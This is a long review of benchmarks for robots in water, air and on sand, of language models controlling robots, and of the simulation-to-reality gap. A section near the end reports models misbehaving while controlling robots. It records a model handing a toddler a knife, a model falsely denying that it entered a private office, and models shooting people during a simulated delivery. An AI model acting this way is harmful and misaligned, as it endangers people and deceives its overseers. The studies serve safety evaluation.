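Perez-Haiek and colleagues tested policies for an underwater vehicle at a marina and a Second World War shipwreck in Malta. The vehicle had to grasp a coloured rod or moor itself to a ladder, rope or post. In 508 trials, including some in a test pool, a small single-task policy called ACT succeeded 47.9% of the time, compared with 7.9% for SmolVLA, a larger vision-language-action model. SmolVLA reacted more slowly and had less underwater training data, so the gap may have little to do with its basic design.

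The trials also allow a rare comparison of day and night at sea. ACT's success rate was 63.9% by day and 49.5% at night for mooring to the ladder, and 42.4% by day and 26.2% at night for grasping the red rod. Each difference is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The rod swayed and left little room for error, while the vehicle could latch on anywhere along the ladder. A lighting test with a fixed rod would not have combined darkness with a moving target.

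Later pool tests measured recognising an object separately from reaching it. The best of 14 policies grabbed a rod in 29 of 30 trials, but the rod was the right colour in only 10. Across three tasks, the policy scored 93.3% when wrong colours counted as partial successes and 72.2% when they did not. It had trained in both calm and artificially turbulent water. A version trained only in calm water succeeded in 55.6% of trials, though it also had fewer demonstrations.

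### Tests in flight

Research on drones that follow spoken or written instructions began mostly in simulated cities and is moving towards real flight, according to *UAV-Flow++* (2026). An earlier project, UAV-Flow, provided real-flight demonstrations for training and a simulator for repeatable tests. A drone benchmark can therefore include real flight data but still be scored in simulation.

Cai, Rao and colleagues (2026) built the 137,000 navigation samples in *AirNav* from real aerial data of cities, but they describe their results on a physical drone as preliminary. *ActiveFly-Bench* (2026) combines 10,000 flight paths with 2,600 questions about what a drone sees. Agents struggled to plan where to look from and to adjust their view, which are separate skills from recognising an object already in view.

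Flight also limits the computer a robot can carry. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists running large models on limited hardware among the main obstacles to real use. In the simplest model of hovering, power use is proportional to weight^1.5, so a drone that is 20% heavier uses about 31% more power. The drone can instead send its images to a computer on the ground, but then it depends on a radio link. Fair reporting of a drone's score should include where the model ran and what happened when the link dropped.

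### Competitions across several media

Competitions have tested sensing, movement and communication together for longer than most benchmarks have. At euRathlon 2015 in Piombino, Italy, 16 teams entered what *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* (2020) describes as the first rescue contest for groups of robots on land, in the air and at sea. They had to map an area by combining data from ground and flying robots, search for missing workers in and around an old building, and find leaks in pipes on land and under water. The teams used specialised robots, with different machines for each medium.

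The DARPA Subterranean Challenge (2017–2021) tested robots in tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes how robots searched for specified objects and earned points for reporting their positions accurately enough. Darkness and dust hampered the cameras, and rock blocked radio signals. A robot that found an object out of radio range earned nothing until its report got through, so teams dropped relays along the way or sent robots back into range. CERBERUS won the final with 23 of 40 possible points, using walking robots and drones together.

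The Mohamed Bin Zayed International Robotics Challenge (MBZIRC) included tasks for both flying and ground robots. The 2017 event had 25 teams, according to *RUR53* (2017), and one task was to land a drone on a moving vehicle. The 2020 tasks included building a wall and fighting a fire. *Skyeye Team at MBZIRC 2020* (2021) reports that a group of flying and ground robots placed seventh among 20 teams in the firefighting challenge.

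A team score may not show which robots earned the points. If a drone earns all of them while the ground vehicle is stuck at the entrance, the total does not measure performance on difficult ground. Organisers could fix this by publishing the points each robot earned in each medium, along with every human intervention. Controlled indoor facilities could also help, because missions there are easier to repeat than trials at sea. *Marinarium* (2026) describes one where a mixed fleet carried out a mission across several domains.

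### Crossing between air and water

A few robots do the work of several by passing through the water's surface. The crossing is a test in its own right, because the forces on the vehicle change within seconds. Suppose a 2 kg vehicle floats neutrally when submerged. If a share $s$ of its volume is under water, its propellers have to supply an upward force of

$$T = mg(1-s).$$

The thrust needed to hold the vehicle up is zero under water, about 10 N when it is half out and about 20 N in the air. Because air is much less dense than water, a propeller has to spin much faster in air to produce the same force, and a propeller that is half in water and half in air produces uneven thrust.

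*Modeling and control of a low-cost multirotor hybrid aerial underwater vehicle* (2025) treats the crossing between air and water as a separate zone, where buoyancy, resistance and "added mass" (the water that the vehicle has to accelerate along with itself) all change with depth. In *TriphiBot* (2026), the robot simply descends into the water, and the main difficulty is taking off again. It floats on the surface, spins up its propellers against the drag of the water and leaves in 1.2 seconds.

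That time shows that the motors are strong enough, but not how often the crossing succeeds. A useful crossing test would count entries and exits separately, over many attempts and at several wave heights. A round trip needs both, so a robot that succeeds at 95% of entries and 80% of exits would complete only 76% of round trips, even if it never failed in either medium.

Robots can also have trouble seeing at the water's surface. *Continuous Ground-Truth Construction and a Recovery Policy for Air–Water Robotic Tracking* (2026) tests whether software can keep following a target as the surface degrades the picture. This ability is separate from the ability to take off, so a robot could have one without the other.

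Wukong-Omni shows how building one robot for land, air and water can reduce its performance in one of them. Each of its four motors turns an air propeller in one direction and, through gears, a combined wheel and water propeller in the other. In tank tests, a plain water propeller produced up to 49.6 N of thrust. Adding a separate wheel around it cut that to 12.1 N. A redesigned version, in which parts of the wheel also push water, reached 36.5 N, about a quarter less than the propeller alone.

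### Sand, snow and mud

Ground can change the physics as well. Most robot simulators treat it as rigid, so a foot stops at the surface. On sand the foot sinks until the grains push back hard enough, and it may slide as it does so. Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*, use a model in which the force on each small patch of the foot grows with its depth. For a flat foot of area $A$ pressing straight down with force $W$, the depth is roughly

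$$z = \frac{W}{\alpha A},$$

where $\alpha$ describes the sand's resistance. With a 35 kg robot on one foot of 200 cm², and sand that resists with 0.3 N per square centimetre for each centimetre of depth, the foot sinks about 6 cm. A landing that doubles the force doubles the depth. A policy that expects the foot to stop at the surface would have its timing and balance wrong at every step.

Kamohara and colleagues trained their humanoid robot in two stages because it can't see how firm the sand is. First, a "teacher" policy learned to walk in simulation, where it was given the firmness. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher using only the recent history of the robot's own movements. The trained robot changes how high it lifts its feet and how often it steps to suit the ground. In tests, it could walk, run and jump on basalt, dry sand and beach sand.

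Training in simulation doesn't always require an exact model of the ground. In 2020, researchers in Zurich showed the four-legged robot ANYmal walking through mud and snow after training only on simulated rigid terrain with widely varied settings. But a four-legged robot tolerates more error than a two-legged one, and walking tolerates more than running or jumping.

Success on sand does not show that a robot can cross mud or snow. Mud can grip a foot as it lifts, while dry sand exerts almost no such force. Snow packs down under load, and a crust may hold briefly before breaking. Terrain tests should therefore report depth and firmness as well as the surface's name, because "snow" can mean a hard-packed path or a drift that reaches the robot's knees.

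### Generality or several specialised designs

Much of the evidence from air, water and land fits the view that people have solved several separate problems, rather than built robots with general ability. Competition teams used different machines for different media. Wukong-Omni has one body, but its designers gave it a separate mode for each medium and accepted less thrust as a trade-off. In the trials by Wu and colleagues, π0.5's training on land gave it no clear advantage over small policies trained from scratch.

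Knowing a test in advance also encourages teams to specialise. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026) describes a European contest for robots at work and in the home, where referees worried that early access to the task board had led teams to tailor their solutions to it. A team that knows the depth of the pool and the shape of the valve can tailor its robot to them in the same way.

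The case for generality is stronger for learning methods than for bodies. ACT was developed on table-top arms, but when trained on underwater demonstrations it could moor a vehicle at a shipwreck. A single trained version, with no adjustment between sites, succeeded in 56.3% of trials on the ladder, 66.7% on the rope and 36.8% on the post. This is generalisation across targets within one medium, which is more than a memorised routine but less than skill across media. A system that can divide a mission sensibly among a drone, a walking robot and a submarine is arguably also general, even though none of its robots is, but only if it chooses the division itself. In most competitions, people designed the division beforehand.

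The amount of new training a policy needs in a new medium would be a better measure of generality than the number of media it can work in. Wu and colleagues used a similar measure to test whether practice in simulated water helped in real water. After that practice, SmolVLA needed one 3.7-minute real recording to match a pilot's sideways steering about as well as it did with 13 real recordings, totalling 28 minutes, and no simulated practice. A tester could apply the same method to a policy trained on land by counting how many underwater demonstrations it and an untrained copy each need to reach, say, 80% success. If the land-trained policy needs 50 and the untrained one 500, much of what it learned on land carries over. If both need 500, the two media require separate skills, even if one policy eventually masters both.

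## Whether ability in text and images carries over to controlling a body

In the underwater tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol was much better at locating a target than at choosing the next movement, even though both tasks were written questions that involved no actual steering. If choosing a movement is that much harder than recognising an object, a high score on questions about a scene may be weak evidence of how well a model can control a body in it.

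In the underwater tests, GPT-6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on both kinds of question, but neither model could usually pick the next move. These results fit the idea that question-answering scores predict which model will act better, but not that a good score predicts a model will act well.

Many roboticists doubted that language models would ever control robots fully. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) lists three of their reasons: the models respond too slowly, judge space poorly and don't understand physical cause and effect well enough. Isola thinks these limits are starting to disappear, though robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

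### Levels of control

A language model rarely controls a robot alone. Other software turns its output into movement, and the level of control describes how much of that work the software does. The table shows what a model might output at each of five levels to put a mug on a rack.

| Level | What the model outputs | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a goal | "Put the mug on the rack" | Finds the mug, plans and moves |
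| Calling ready-made skills | "Pick up mug", then "place on rack" | Carries out each skill |
| Writing code | A program that turns sensor readings into movements | Runs the program many times a second |
| Moving the gripper | "4 cm left, 2 cm down, close" | Works out the joint movements |
| Commanding motors | A turning force for each joint | Passes the commands to the motors |

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn and colleagues, 2022), which Isola cites as early work in this field, used ready-made skills. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the instruction, and a separate model estimated the skill's chance of success from the robot's current position. The two estimates were multiplied, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest product. For example, "pick up the mug" might score 0.6 for usefulness but 0.2 for chance of success, because the mug is out of reach,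 while "go to the counter" scores 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.12 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter first.

A simple model shows why a score depends on the level. If a model chooses the right thing to do with probability $u$, and the robot then carries it out with probability $e$, the success rate is

$$S = u \times e .$$

Suppose model A chooses the right action 95% of the time and model B 75% of the time. In a high-level test, where both use ready-made skills that work 90% of the time, A succeeds in about 86% of trials and B in 68%. In a low-level test, where both must command the motors themselves and only 5% of their attempted movements work, they succeed in about 5% and 4%. The low-level test would need thousands of trials to detect a difference that is obvious in the high-level test. But the high-level test can't show whether either model could move a robot arm without the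 ready-made skills.

### The same models at several levels

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested how well twelve language models could control several bodies. The simplest bodies came from simulated control problems, such as balancing a pendulum. The others included three simulated robots: a four-legged Unitree Go2, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, and an arm with seven. Depending on the task, the models commanded the robot directly, wrote a program, trained a new policy or supervised a ready-made one.

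Controlling the legged robots' motors in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4 a second even without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore paused the simulator between model calls in the balancing tests. The scores from those tests show what the models might do if they were roughly 200 to 400 times faster.

| Task | What the model controlled | Result |
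|---|---|---|
| Humanoid gets up from the floor | Motors, its own program or a policy it trained | No model succeeded |
| Four-legged robot keeps its balance | Its own program | Nearly two seconds for the best models |
| Arm does kitchen tasks from LIBERO | Movements of the gripper | 0 to 5.5% of trials, depending on the model |
| Four-legged robot completes 11 navigation tasks | Speed and direction, with a ready-made walking policy | Average score of 54 out of 100 for the best model |

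Claude Mythos Preview had the best results on both the arm and the navigation tasks. It scored 5.5% on the arm tasks, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 44% on LIBERO-10. The two tests used different sets of tasks and different software between the model and the arm, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the newer model alone.

Every language model scored much higher on the LIBERO tasks when it supervised MolmoAct, a ready-made vision-language-action model, than when it moved the gripper itself. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Yet every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed, several of the stronger language models had some successes, and Mythos Preview did best.

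These results are compatible. Suppose the policy succeeds in a share $v$ of trials by itself, and the supervisor spoils a share $r$ of those successes and rescues a share $q$ of the failures. The combined success rate is

$$S = v(1-r) + (1-v)q .$$

With $v = 0.9$, $r = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$, supervision lowers the success rate from 90% to 84%, because there are far more successes to spoil than failures to rescue. If the policy always fails, the same supervisor raises the rate from zero to 30%. This may explain why Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models on the familiar tasks. It overrode MolmoAct too often on those tasks, though frequent overrides help when the policy is wrong.

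### Knowing where the robot is

Small pieces of information about position helped the models more than most extra images did. When Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor it could move over the gripper camera's image to read the object and distance at that point, its success rate on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading improved every model's navigation. Depth maps contain much more information but made little difference, so the models seem to have had trouble extracting the few numbers they needed.

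The researchers also replaced the camera images with detailed text descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the text than with the images, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models evidently got spatial information from the images that was missing from the descriptions. In this respect, skill with images carries over to control, and does so better in newer models.

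Errors of perception caused failures in trials with a physical Go2 robot. In one task, the robot had to find a table about 25 feet (7.6 m) away, marked with a large blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and drove the robot towards the door until someone stopped it. No model could guide the robot around a loop of office corridors using only its camera. Some missed openings, and others acted as if they had turned a corner when they hadn't. The researchers ran too few physical trials to estimate success rates, but the failures resembled those in the simulator.

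In one simulated test, a model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to give all its movement commands in advance, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, while other models needed several. On a longer, harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after twenty practice runs. They had learned a particular sequence of movements more than a general way of turning a map into a plan.

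### Project Fetch

Writing software for a robot is closer to what language models already do well. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other. Claude couldn't do the work alone at that time and got stuck connecting to the robot.

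In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to move on. For the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361 minutes.

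But Opus 4.7 failed at the fetching itself. Its program could move the robot behind the ball, but couldn't correct the ball's path well enough to bring it back. After some practice, the human volunteers could bring the ball back using a hand controller, but they also failed to write a program that did it. One of Anthropic's more experienced roboticists did write one, so the robot was physically capable of the task. The speed-up of 19 to 38 times therefore applies to connecting sensors and writing software, and is almost no evidence about steering in response to a moving object.

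### Ten tasks for a humanoid

Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 in November 2026, a month after previewing a test on real robot arms. Language models control a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a head camera in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice trials per task, each in a new scene. It can keep only the notes, code and other files it writes, which a fresh copy of the model then uses in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Details such as the melody or the shelf height also change, so a memorised sequence of movements is of limited use.

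Each trial scores up to 100, with partial credit.

| Model | Successful trials out of 100 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Success rates differed widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Like every other model, it also walked to the goal without disturbing a package in all ten navigation trials. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It never succeeded at loading laundry, which leaves 21 successes in 50 trials on the other five tasks, including carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants.

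The models did worst at household loading. In 90 dishwasher trials across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished a trial with any laundry in the washing machine. In RoboCasa365, a policy trained on demonstrations of household tasks succeeded at loading a dishwasher 47% of the time, though with a different robot and simulator. Together, the results suggest that loading a dishwasher is possible in simulation, but that general knowledge and five practice trials are not enough.

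The need for precision doesn't fully explain the failures, because seating a part on a cart also requires accurate placement. Laundry bends and tangles, and a plate has to be lifted from a flat table and released between the prongs of a rack. The piano and abacus stay in place while the robot presses keys or slides beads, and much of the difficulty is working out the right answer. A model can therefore do well on the piano and abacus tasks mainly because of abilities it already has in text and images.

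Every model scored 100% on walking to a goal, so the task no longer helps distinguish between the models. The scores also need careful interpretation. If a ready-made controller keeps the robot upright, the task tests navigation but not balance. Berman and colleagues found that no model could get the same type of humanoid to stand up when it had to control the joints itself.

### Understanding an instruction and carrying it out

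RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark with 78 tasks, gives separate scores for following instructions, understanding space, coping with disturbances and general manipulation. In October 2026 its developers tested four language models, all connected to the robots through the same control software. The technology outlet 机器之心 describes the results in detail in *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026).

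| System | Type | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Dedicated robot policy | 77.54 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Dedicated robot policy | 76.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Language model | 76.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Language model | 75.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model | 70.91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Language model | 66.86 |

The top four are within two points of each other, but their points came from different tasks. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol all beat the best dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space. On general manipulation, which includes opening doors and pouring, the four language models scored 39 to 47 and the dedicated policies 63 to 66. A language model is a reasonable choice for a robot that sorts objects by description, but a dedicated policy is the better choice for pouring drinks. Gemini 4 Argon's scores are harder to compare because it ran with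 less reasoning than the other three language models.

When trying to lift a pot, GPT-6 Astra recognised it but didn't work out how to grasp it by itself, and approached it with its grippers at awkward angles. After the researchers added instructions on how to grasp the pot, the model lined the grippers up with the handles and lifted it steadily. But when controlling a hand with 20 finger joints, the model couldn't pick up a bowl even after the researchers supplied the positions and shapes of the fingers and palm.

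All four language models scored lower on instruction following when the developers degraded their images by dropping frames at random, blocking part of the lens and adding noise. Opus 5.5 lost about 20 points, Gemini 4 Argon 26, GPT-6 Astra 32 and GPT-6.1 Sol 77, which took GPT-6.1 Sol from its normal score of 95.5 to about 18. A buyer couldn't have predicted this drop from the normal score, and relying on that score could leave them with a robot that stops working when its lens gets dirty.

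Further tests removed parts of the system around GPT-6 Astra:

| Removed | Successes | Effort per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on how far a movement missed its target | 90% to 80% | 16.7 to 35.6 planning decisions |
| Depth information | 90% to 80% | 118.8 to 158.2 control steps |
| History of earlier actions | 4 of 4 layouts to 2 of 4 | 27.5 to 66.5 planning decisions |

The fall from 90% to 80% was measured on ten tasks, so it could be due to a single task. The change in effort is more informative. Without feedback, the model could still see the scene but needed about twice as many decisions to correct its errors. Without a history, it picked up a block, then kept repeating similar attempts to place it. Wallstreetcn also reports that removing depth information shortened the average run time although the robot took more steps, perhaps because the model had less information to process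 before each decision.

The removal tests show that an ability such as remembering a recent attempt depends on both the model and the system around it. If the control software deletes the record of the last grasp, even a model with an excellent memory for text can't recall that grasp.

### Gains from one model to the next

Newer general models also tend to be better at controlling robots. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, it drew attention for its skill at three-dimensional modelling. Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* how an OpenAI robotics employee later connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version was remarkably good. One painting is only a demonstration, but larger tests soon supported the same conclusion.

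Ember-0, a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF, has 16 tasks for real two-armed robots, with 30 trials of each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 19.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. With 480 trials per model, chance can't plausibly explain a gain that large. The new model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt; earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid trials.

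These gains would be strong evidence of carry-over if OpenAI had not trained either model for robotics, but the scores can't establish whether it did. The evidence from Claude is clearer, because Ilie and colleagues attribute its progress to general scaling rather than a concerted effort to improve robotics. Better coding is one likely cause, but probably not the only one, since Playground finds that robot skill is now outpacing coding skill.

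### Safe answers and unsafe actions

A model's refusal in conversation to endanger a child is reassuring only if its values carry over to controlling a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always gave helpful, honest and harmless answers when the scenarios were written hypotheticals, but they behaved much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

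The researchers warn that these are not real-world rates, because they designed the experiments to bring out failures. A household robot running Haiku 5.5 would not necessarily hand a toddler a knife 30% of the time, or even 1% of the time. The difference between the text and robot rates is more meaningful than either rate alone, since the situations were the same. It supports the researchers' conclusion that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be when it controls a robot.

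Perception errors probably explain much of the contrast. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, which fits other models' trouble with reflections and corridors. A written scenario can state that the object is a knife and the person is a toddler, while a robot has to work out both from its camera. A model that mistakes the knife for a spoon can do something dangerous without any change in its values.

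A lack of physical knowledge could produce similar behaviour. A model might recognise the knife and try to put it somewhere safe, but misjudge how far a toddler can reach. The pot-lifting trial shows that a model can identify an object correctly and still lack the knowledge to handle it, though the trial did not test safety.

Neither explanation fits the office case well. If Fable 5.1 knew that it had entered the office, its denial was dishonest even if its vision was poor. Separating the 62 cases where the model knew where it was from those where it only suspected would strengthen the evidence, because a model that is unsure of its location may give a false answer through overconfidence rather than dishonesty.

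Two other tests suggest that values don't always carry over. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued with the delivery. Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs, though some people might defend the use of force in that case. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, but no shots in 30 runs of a scene is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

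The group Robocurve ran its RoboHarm benchmark on real two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot policy called MolmoAct2 explicitly refused only 22 times in 300 trials of five hazardous tasks, according to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026). Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were divided evenly, that model refused the task every time, so at least one model could recognise a dangerous request while controlling an arm. The low number of refusals is a poor measure of harm by itself, because a robot can also fail at a dangerous task without refusing it.

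A follow-up experiment could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time. Testers could leave the model in control of the robot but add a correct written description of the scene to each image. If Haiku 5.5 stopped bringing the knife, perception was probably the cause. If it continued, the testers could also state what would happen after each available action, which would supply physical knowledge the model might lack. If it still handed over the knife after being told that the toddler would be cut, neither perception nor missing physical knowledge would explain the failure.

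## Why success in simulation may not carry over to a real robot

Most scores for language models that control robots, including GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes in 100 humanoid trials, come from simulators. A policy that does well in a simulator may depend on something the simulator gets wrong or leaves out.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap itself from the performance gap, the difference it makes to a particular policy $\pi$:

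$$G(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right| ,$$

where $J$ is the policy's average reward per trial or, more simply, its success rate. Two policies can face the same reality gap and have very different performance gaps. If a simulator exaggerates how well rubber fingers grip, a policy that squeezes hard may lose nothing, while one that squeezes lightly drops the mug. A simulator therefore doesn't have to be exact to be useful. The formula ignores direction, but some policies do better on a real robot than in simulation.

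### Where simulators differ from the physical world

The table summarises the main differences, drawing mostly on the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues.

| Source | In a typical simulator | On a real robot | How a policy can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering and camera noise | Clean images, ideal lenses, exact depth | Flare, distortion, missing or false depth readings | It misses an object or treats a doorway as a wall |
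| Friction and contact | A few contact points with simple friction | Surfaces deform, stick and slip | The object slides out of the grip |
| Soft objects and fluids | Rigid bodies, often no liquids | Cloth folds, sponges compress, liquids slosh | It reaches for a shape that the object no longer has |
| Motor response | Motors produce the commanded force at once | Motors lag, gears have play, battery voltage drops | The arm overshoots, shakes or lacks force |
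| Delays | Images and commands arrive immediately | Messages arrive late or get lost | It responds to an outdated scene |
| Wear | The robot never ages | Gears loosen and parts heat up | Accuracy drifts over time |
| People | Scripted movements and simple reactions | People hesitate, change direction or reach in | It relies on a person stepping aside |

Small errors in these quantities can decide whether a trial succeeds. Suppose two fingers lift a mug of mass $m$, each pressing with force $N$. Friction holds the mug if

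$$2\mu N \ge mg ,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A 0.3 kg mug needs about 2.5 N from each finger if $\mu = 0.6$, but 4.9 N if $\mu = 0.3$. A policy that learned to press with 3 N in a simulator set to 0.6 would succeed every time there and drop every mug with the lower friction.

Motor lag can cause problems even when the policy commands the right force. In a simple model, a motor with lag $T$ reaches a share $1 - e^{-t/T}$ of the commanded force after time $t$. If $T$ is 50 milliseconds and the policy sends a command every 20 milliseconds, the motor reaches only 33% of the new force before the next command arrives. A policy trained with motors that respond instantly may react to the shortfall by commanding more force, then overshoot when the motor catches up.

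Simulators also differ in what they leave out. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes Matterport3D, a navigation simulator with realistic images from scanned buildings but no physics engine. The robot jumps between viewpoints 2.25 m apart on average, so a perfect score there is no evidence that it could drive over a rug. ThreeDWorld can simulate cloth and fluids, but such detail takes more computing power.

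### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training by trial and error reinforces whatever earns a reward, including movements that work only because of a flaw in the simulator. Suppose a crude simulator checks for collisions every 20 milliseconds. A fingertip 10 mm thick, moving at 1 m/s, travels 20 mm between checks, so it can pass through a plate 3 mm thick without the simulator detecting contact. Training would favour this route because it is quicker than going around the plate, but the same movement on a real robot would break the plate.

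The problem doesn't require such an obvious flaw. Write a policy's simulated score as

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi) ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the simulator's error for that policy. Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score favours a high $\varepsilon$ as well as real skill. For example, imagine 1,000 policies that all succeed 50% of the time in reality, with simulator errors that are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of them would score about 66% in simulation, on average, and still only 50% on the robot. A longer search would make the simulated score look better without improving the real one.

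Policies can also exploit the way a simulator sets up each trial. *HyperSim* (2026), which describes a system for generating training data, suggests that policies trained on objects that never move come to rely on the object's initial position and make little use of later camera images. The system therefore moves the target suddenly as the gripper closes in, so that the policy has to keep using new images. Rewards can cause a similar problem if they depend on information available only in simulation, such as the exact force of every collision.

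### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation tries to prevent a policy from relying on any one version of the simulator. Let $\xi$ be a list of the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass, motor delay, lighting and camera position. The procedure is:

1. Choose a distribution $p(\xi)$, for example friction anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.
2. Draw a value of $\xi$ and set up the simulator with it.
3. Run the policy and record its return, the total reward over the trial.
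4. Repeat for many draws, adjusting the policy to raise its average return.
5. Run the finished policy on the real robot, in the hope that the robot and its surroundings fall within the range.

In symbols, training looks for

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[ J_{\xi}(\pi) \big] ,$$

where $J_{\xi}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in the simulator with settings $\xi$.

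The average success rate in simulation can be misleading. If the mug policy settles on a grip of 4.9 N, it holds the mug whenever the friction coefficient is at least 0.3, which covers 83% of the range from 0.2 to 0.8. But the coefficient is redrawn for every trial only in simulation. If a real mug's coefficient is 0.25, the policy drops it every time. A grip of 7.4 N would cover the whole range, but might crush a paper cup. If the mug is wet and its coefficient is 0.15, even 7.4 N is too little.

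A wider range of simulator settings doesn't help when the simulator lacks the relevant effect. For example, no setting for friction or mass makes a rigid block behave like a sponge. Very wide ranges can also make the task so hard that training produces a slow, overcautious policy or fails entirely. One method starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy succeeds. Another lets the policy infer the current conditions from the robot's recent movements, as with the humanoid that learned to walk on sand.

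*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, used this approach to train policies to imitate 1.7 million simulated demonstrations generated by scripted planners. The simulations varied the lights, surface textures, friction, inertia, joint damping, camera positions and starting poses. They also disturbed the planners' movements so that the data included recoveries from errors. Without any training on real robots, the main policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real tabletop trials. A version of π0.5 trained on large amounts of real-robot data succeeded in 39.2%.

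The trials covered picking up and placing rigid objects. The team left out soft objects and tasks involving complex contact because the simulator could not represent them accurately enough. Opening doors was harder to transfer. A specialist policy succeeded in 77.7% of simulated trials but opened the door in only two of nine real ones. Hardware faults disrupted the real trials, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the reality gap.

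Adding more classes of object to the training data raised the success rate in simulation, but the success rate on the real robot soon levelled off. Each real-robot result came from only 30 trials, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement.

### Measuring the robot and adding real data

Instead of training across a wide range of conditions, engineers can measure the real robot and set the simulator to match, which they call system identification. This can produce a more precise policy, because the policy doesn't have to allow for conditions that never occur. But the measurements become outdated as parts wear, and different settings can fit the same data. For example, a 0.5 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a 1 kg block with a coefficient of 0.2 both take about 2 N to push slowly across a table. A robot can't distinguish them from this force alone, but lifting takes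 4.9 N for the first block and 9.8 N for the second.

When the simulator's equations are wrong, no choice of settings will make the simulation match reality. Engineers can then train a second model to predict the simulator's errors and correct them. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such corrections for the air forces on fast drones and for soft robotic arms. Engineers can also combine the methods, using measurements to decide where to centre the range for domain randomisation.

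Data from a real robot includes effects that nobody thought to simulate, but it is expensive and often comes from only one or two places. *Zero-HLM* (2026) gives a useful comparison for a humanoid that has to walk to an object and handle it. All the policies started from the same general robot model, GR00T N1.7, and then trained on data for the tasks:

| Additional training data | Real success rate |
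|---|---|
| 100 simulated demonstrations per task | 43.3% |
| 100 real demonstrations per task | 46.7% |
| 800 simulated demonstrations per task | 66.7% |

Equal numbers of simulated and real demonstrations were about equally useful, but the researchers could produce many more simulated ones. When they changed the robot's starting position, the table or the objects, a policy trained on varied simulated data succeeded in 69% of real trials, compared with 23% for the one trained on real demonstrations. *SimVLA* (2026) found a similar advantage for simulated data on a mobile robot, compared with a version of π0.5 given 50 real demonstrations from the test setting.

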